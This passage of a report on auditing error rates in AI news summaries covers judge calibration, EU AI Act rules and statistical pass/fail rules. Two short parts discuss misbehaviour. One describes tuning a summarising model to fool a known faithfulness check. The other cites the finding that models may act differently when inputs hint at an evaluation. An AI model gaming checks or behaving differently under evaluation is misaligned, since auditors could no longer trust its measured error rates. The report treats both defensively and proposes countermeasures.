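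This advantage disappears if the check behaves differently on the new summaries. A model that paraphrases more freely may cause more false alarms, as the wording check did in an earlier example, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate is then more than double the true rate. Subtler errors are more dangerous for an audit because the check detects fewer of them, so a model whose error rate is well above its 2% target could appear to meet it. If the new model's true rate were 4% and the check detected 40% of its errors, Rogan-Gladen would give an estimate of 1.9%. The near-zero correlations that Zhong and Litman found for summaries by stronger models suggest this risk is realistic. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length and style may affect a judge, and suggest estimating its error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

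Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers compare two models using one shared calibration. Any difference in the judge's error rates between the two models biases the comparison, and the Rogan-Gladen formula multiplies that bias by 1/J. With a J of 0.75, as in the example, a false alarm rate that is 1 point higher for one model adds about 1.3 points to that model's estimated error rate. With a J of 0.3, the same difference would add more than 3 points.

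Fiedler's test on real data used multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two models answered and two others judged. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. With Mistral Large as the judge and a shared calibration, the Rogan-Gladen estimate had Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

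Calibrating Rogan-Gladen separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Weighted prediction-powered inference, also with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points.

In biology, the difference between the two values of J was well outside the range of chance, which gave a clear warning. In mathematics, the intervals for that difference included zero, so there was no such warning. The two models were almost equally accurate there (a gap of 0.3 points), but Rogan-Gladen with shared calibration still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Fiedler advises researchers to report J for each model, together with the difference and its interval, but treats a reassuring result as necessary rather than sufficient.

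For rare errors, even that diagnostic requires many labels. An auditor would need labels for about 2,200 faithful summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that the false alarm rate had risen from 5% to 7%. The detection rate is even harder to verify because a random sample of 500 contains only about ten unfaithful summaries. If the check catches eight of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Confirming that an old calibration still applies could therefore take about as many labels as measuring the new model's error rate from scratch.

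Replacing the check takes much less work if the summarising model stays the same, because the auditor can run the new check on the old calibration sample, which is already labelled. A new summarising model writes summaries that nobody has labelled, so the auditor needs a fresh labelled sample.

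## What an error-rate target and its audit would have to specify

An auditor can estimate an error rate and its uncertainty, but enforcement also requires a limit on that rate. Broadcasters have asked regulators to act on errors in AI-generated news, and the EU has new rules for AI-generated text, but neither the request nor the rules set such a limit.

### What broadcasters, laws and standards now ask for

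In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU urged national and EU regulators to use existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information, and called independent monitoring of AI assistants essential. In July 2026, according to Advanced Television, it asked for concrete, enforceable ways to hold AI companies accountable for the accuracy of their AI-generated news. The EBU and its partners then put three requests to a United Nations meeting on AI governance, none of which included a maximum error rate. The closest to an audit came from the children's charity 5Rights, which wants developers to prove that systems affecting children are safe and accurate before releasing them.

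Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state that level and the metric behind it, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement, so the article could cover a tool that summarises job applications for a recruiter but would not cover one that summarises the news for readers.

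The article doesn't define "appropriate", and the think tank paper *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2025) treats its practical meaning as an open question. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The EU postponed the rules partly so that companies would have technical standards to follow first.

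Article 50(4) of the same Act does cover some news summaries, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) give the example of a newspaper website that carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary unless that exception applies. The rule does not cover a chatbot's news summary that only the person who requested it can see, so it excludes most of what the EBU tested.

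The guidelines allow an exception to labelling only if a human reviewer who knows the subject examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. An automated faithfulness check doesn't count, however accurate it is. The exception also lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off. But the article sets no standard of accuracy for labelled text, so a publisher could comply with it by labelling every summary without checking any.

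Technical standards cannot yet fill the gap. ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, was still a draft in autumn 2026, when Finland's standards body was inviting comments until 4 November (SFS, 2026). According to its table of contents, DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) has about one page on automatic summarisation out of more than 100. The headings include human evaluation protocols and older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, but none mentions faithfulness. A high ROUGE score would be poor evidence of a low error rate, because ROUGE only counts overlapping words.

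In January 2026 NIST, the US federal standards agency, published voluntary draft guidance called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the EU, built on that draft and published more specific advice in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to improve reliability. It offers no pass mark because it is mainly about tests of what models can do and leaves the interpretation of results to others.

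None of these laws, standards or guidelines sets a maximum error rate for summaries. No regulator elsewhere appears to have set one either, although rules for particular industries are hard to survey.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, regards an error rate above 2% as likely to influence the decisions of people who use its reports (*Annual report on the EU budget*, 2025). It estimated that 3.6% of spending in 2024 broke the rules, and *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports an estimate of 3.8% for 2025. The 2% threshold was chosen for public money, so it doesn't show that 2% would be right for news. But the court's experience is useful because it has had to defend its definition of an error and its sample to the people it audits.

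### An audit protocol

If a regulator required that no more than 2% of summaries contain errors, the audit would first need a written definition of error, fixed before anyone labels a summary. Otherwise, whoever reports the result can choose the definition that suits them. In the collection by Ding and colleagues, for example, counting sentences that need outside knowledge as errors raised the error rate by more than half. The definition should also state the unit being counted, how serious an error must be to count, and what support means when there are several source articles.

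The EBU's (2025) toolkit, which classifies the ways AI assistants go wrong on news, offers a starting point for defining an error. An auditor would have to mark which of its categories count, because some concern tone or refusals. The Court of Auditors counts a payment as an error if it breaks even one requirement, including when the project succeeds. It did so for a French biogas plant that is now in use, because the company had awarded the construction contract to a firm in its own group. Even with a definition like this, disputes continue over how to calculate the rate, and European Interest's *Commission pledges more alignment with auditors on EU budget checks* describes talks on this between the court and the European Commission.

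The sample should be a random selection of real outputs, each saved with the exact text the model read. Invented test questions can be much easier or harder than real ones, and a web page may change before anyone checks it, as happened in the study of AI Overviews. The auditor should draw the random numbers that select the sample after the developer has locked its records, so that the developer can't remove embarrassing cases. The records should include requests that the model declined, because otherwise a developer could lower its error rate by having the model refuse difficult stories.

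Two people should independently label each summary without knowing which model wrote it or the automated check's result. A third person should resolve disagreements, also without seeing that result. Hiding the result prevents the annotators from adopting the check's mistakes. Having a second annotator is especially important when errors are rare.

Suppose 2% of summaries are unfaithful, and each annotator misses 20% of those and wrongly objects to 2% of faithful ones. A single annotator would report 3.6% as unfaithful, and more than half of those objections would be false. If two annotators make their mistakes independently and an adjudicator resolves 90% of their disagreements correctly, the reported rate is 2.3%. Most of the remaining excess over the true rate comes from the adjudicator's mistakes.

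If an LLM judge helps to select or correct the labels, the auditor should keep its version, prompt and settings constant, because an unannounced update could look like a change in the summaries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs can still vary at the setting meant to remove randomness, and that different hosting companies may run the same model in materially different ways. The auditor should record the host, keep the judge's full output, and run the judge twice on some summaries to count how many verdicts change.

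Each summarising model and each type of news needs a fresh calibration sample, because old labels may not apply to a new model's mistakes and a pooled rate can hide a high error rate in one category. Suppose 80% of a service's summaries are about sport and 1% of those are unfaithful, while the other 20% are about wars and elections and 6% of those are unfaithful. The overall rate is 2%. The Court of Auditors found a similar contrast in the 2024 budget, with an error rate of 5.2% for spending under complex rules and no material error in about a third of the areas it audited.

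Finally, the auditor should publish an interval for every rate, along with the number of labels and errors behind it. A bare estimate of 1.8% could come from 55 summaries or 5,500. The interval also has to allow for summaries of the same story, which tend to share errors. If the sample has m summaries per story, and errors within a story have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

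1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five summaries per story and a correlation of 0.25 between labels for the same story, the design effect is 2, so 1,000 labels give about as much information as 500 independent ones. NIST has published statistical models that measure this kind of uncertainty more precisely in many cases, and illustrated them with results from 22 language models.

### Passing or failing a 2% limit

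Suppose people label 500 independent summaries chosen at random. A regulator could pass the system if its estimated error rate is below 2%, which allows up to nine errors. Or it could require the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate to be below 2%, which allows up to four errors and gives a system whose true rate is above 2% at most a 5% chance of passing. The table shows how often systems with different true error rates would pass, assuming the labels are correct.

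| True error rate | Estimate below 2%, 500 labels | Upper bound below 2%, 500 labels | Upper bound below 2%, 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% | 89% | over 99% |
| 1% | 97% | 44% | over 99% |
| 1.5% | 78% | 13% | 65% |
| 2% | 46% | 3% | 5% |
| 3% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

If a system passes or fails on its estimated error rate alone, readers bear the risk that a bad system passes by chance. A system whose true error rate is slightly above the limit passes almost half the time, and a developer with a poor system benefits from a small audit. With only 50 labels, a system with a true error rate of 3% would pass 22% of the time, because that is the chance that the sample contains no errors.

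When the upper bound decides whether a system passes, the developer bears the risk that a system that meets the target will fail. With 500 labels, a system with half the permitted error rate would fail more than half the time. The developer can reduce this risk by paying for more labels. With fewer than 149 labels, even an audit that finds no errors can't show that the system meets the target. This is the better rule for a developer who wants to advertise an error rate of no more than 2%, since the developer chose to make the claim and has the records to support it.

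To impose a fine, however, the regulator should have to show that the system broke the limit. The lower bound would then have to be above 2%, which takes at least 16 errors in 500. With five to 15 errors, the audit proves neither compliance nor a breach, and the regulator should say so. The regulator can collect more labels, but it needs to plan this in advance. If it recalculated the bound after every new batch and stopped at the first pass, a system above the limit would get several chances to pass by luck.

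Labeling mistakes can also affect whether a model passes. If a model made no errors in 500 summaries, the single annotator in the earlier example would still report about ten, and the model would almost certainly fail the upper-bound rule. Two annotators and an adjudicator would report about two, and the model would usually pass.

### Meeting the target without better summaries

A developer who knows which check the auditor uses can train a model to score well on it. This is a serious problem if the auditor judges the model by the check's raw error rate, since even empty phrases can raise some checks' scores, but much less serious if the auditor relies on fresh human labels.

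The check from the previous section detects 80% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of faithful summaries and has a raw rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. If the developer trains its model against this check until the check detects only 30% of errors and wrongly flags only 2.4% of faithful summaries, the raw rate falls to 3.0%, although the summaries are no more faithful than before. An auditor who reused the old calibration with the Rogan-Gladen formula would get a negative error rate. Meanwhile, the share of unflagged summaries that are unfaithful rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. People who label 250 of them will find three or four errors on average instead of one, and the stratified estimate will still average 2%, but it will be less precise than before the training.

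The auditor can also run a second check that the developer has never seen. If the known check flags far fewer summaries than last year but the hidden one flags as many as before, the developer has probably tuned its model to the known check. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a precedent for secret test material, a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that process images as well as text. But secrecy makes results harder to challenge, so a hidden check should trigger more human labelling rather than a penalty. The auditor could publish the hidden check after each round and replace it.

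Real outputs have another advantage over a test set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. When auditors sample summaries from ordinary use, the inputs contain no such clue, because the auditors choose the summaries after the model has written them.

A model can also meet the target with summaries that are faithful but useless. "There was an incident in Leeds" is a faithful summary of the warehouse article, and so is a copy of the article's first sentence. A target that limits only unfaithful summaries encourages both, and many automated checks already tend to pass copied wording.

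The remedy is to measure coverage on the same sample. Before seeing any summary, people list the key facts of each source, and annotators then record how many the summary conveys. For the warehouse article, the four key facts might be the fire, the injuries, the police investigation and the absence of staff. The vague summary conveys none of them clearly, and the copied sentence conveys one. A developer would have to stay below the error limit and above a minimum for coverage, and summaries would have a maximum length so that the developer couldn't pass by copying the whole article. The auditor could report the share of copied text separately, since copying isn't an error and readers may not mind it.

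Coverage is harder to judge than faithfulness because people disagree about which facts are important, so the minimum coverage shouldn't be very demanding. A reasonable minimum might be the coverage that the developer's previous model achieved on the same articles. This would at least stop a developer from lowering its error rate by leaving things out.

### Access and cost

Outside researchers usually can't draw the sample the protocol requires. The EBU and the researchers who studied AI Overviews had to submit their own questions. They couldn't sample real users' questions or see exactly which text the model had read. Users' questions may be private, so a developer can reasonably object to handing them over, but an auditor could work on the developer's premises, remove personal details before labelling and publish only totals. If a developer refuses access, outsiders can still publish a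 rate for their own questions, as long as they don't present it as the rate users experience.

A newspaper that summarises its own articles already has the sources and summaries in its archive, so cost is a greater difficulty than access. *UniSumEval* spent roughly $15 per summary. At that rate, labelling 500 summaries would cost $7,500 and labelling 3,000 would cost $45,000. Separate samples of 3,000 for five types of news would cost $225,000, and more if journalists did the work or each summary drew on ten articles.

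That is little for a company whose summaries reach billions of people, but a lot for a local paper. The number of labels needed hardly depends on how many summaries a service produces, so a large service pays far less per reader. Similarly, the European Court of Auditors examined 812 transactions for 2024, when the EU budget paid out €191.1 billion. A regulator could require the full audit only from services above a certain size. Labelling flagged and unflagged summaries separately can also reduce the cost of an estimate, though it does less to lower the upper bound.

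### Trends instead of limits

A regulator could also require developers to publish their error rates every year without setting a limit, and there is a good case for starting this way. Nobody has shown that 2% is the right figure for news, and a regulator could not defend any figure without knowing, for example, how often human editors' summaries fail the same audit. A trend is also less sensitive to disputes over definitions. If annotators are too strict by the same amount every year, the change from year to year will still be right even though the level is wrong. And without a limit at 2%, a developer at 2.1% has no special reason to manipulate its result.

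Error rates from different years are comparable only if the definition of an error, the labelling rules and the mix of news stay the same. A year with more wars and elections could make an unchanged model look worse. To separate changes in the model from changes in the news, an auditor can have the old and new models summarise the same articles and give both sets of summaries to the same annotators. The articles must be recent enough that neither model saw them in training.

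Tracking the error rate from year to year doesn't save much labelling. An auditor would need about 2,300 independent labels in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. In smaller audits, the measured change would mostly be noise. A trend can also make a poor system look good, since a fall from 12% to 8% looks better than a steady 1%.

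The Court of Auditors publishes both a yearly estimate of the error rate in spending and a 2% threshold to compare it with. Its estimates for the last three years were 5.6%, 3.6% and 3.8%, so errors fell sharply and then levelled off, but stayed above the threshold. A regulator for AI summaries could begin with yearly estimates and add a threshold once several audits had shown what error rates good systems achieve and how closely separate teams of annotators agree.
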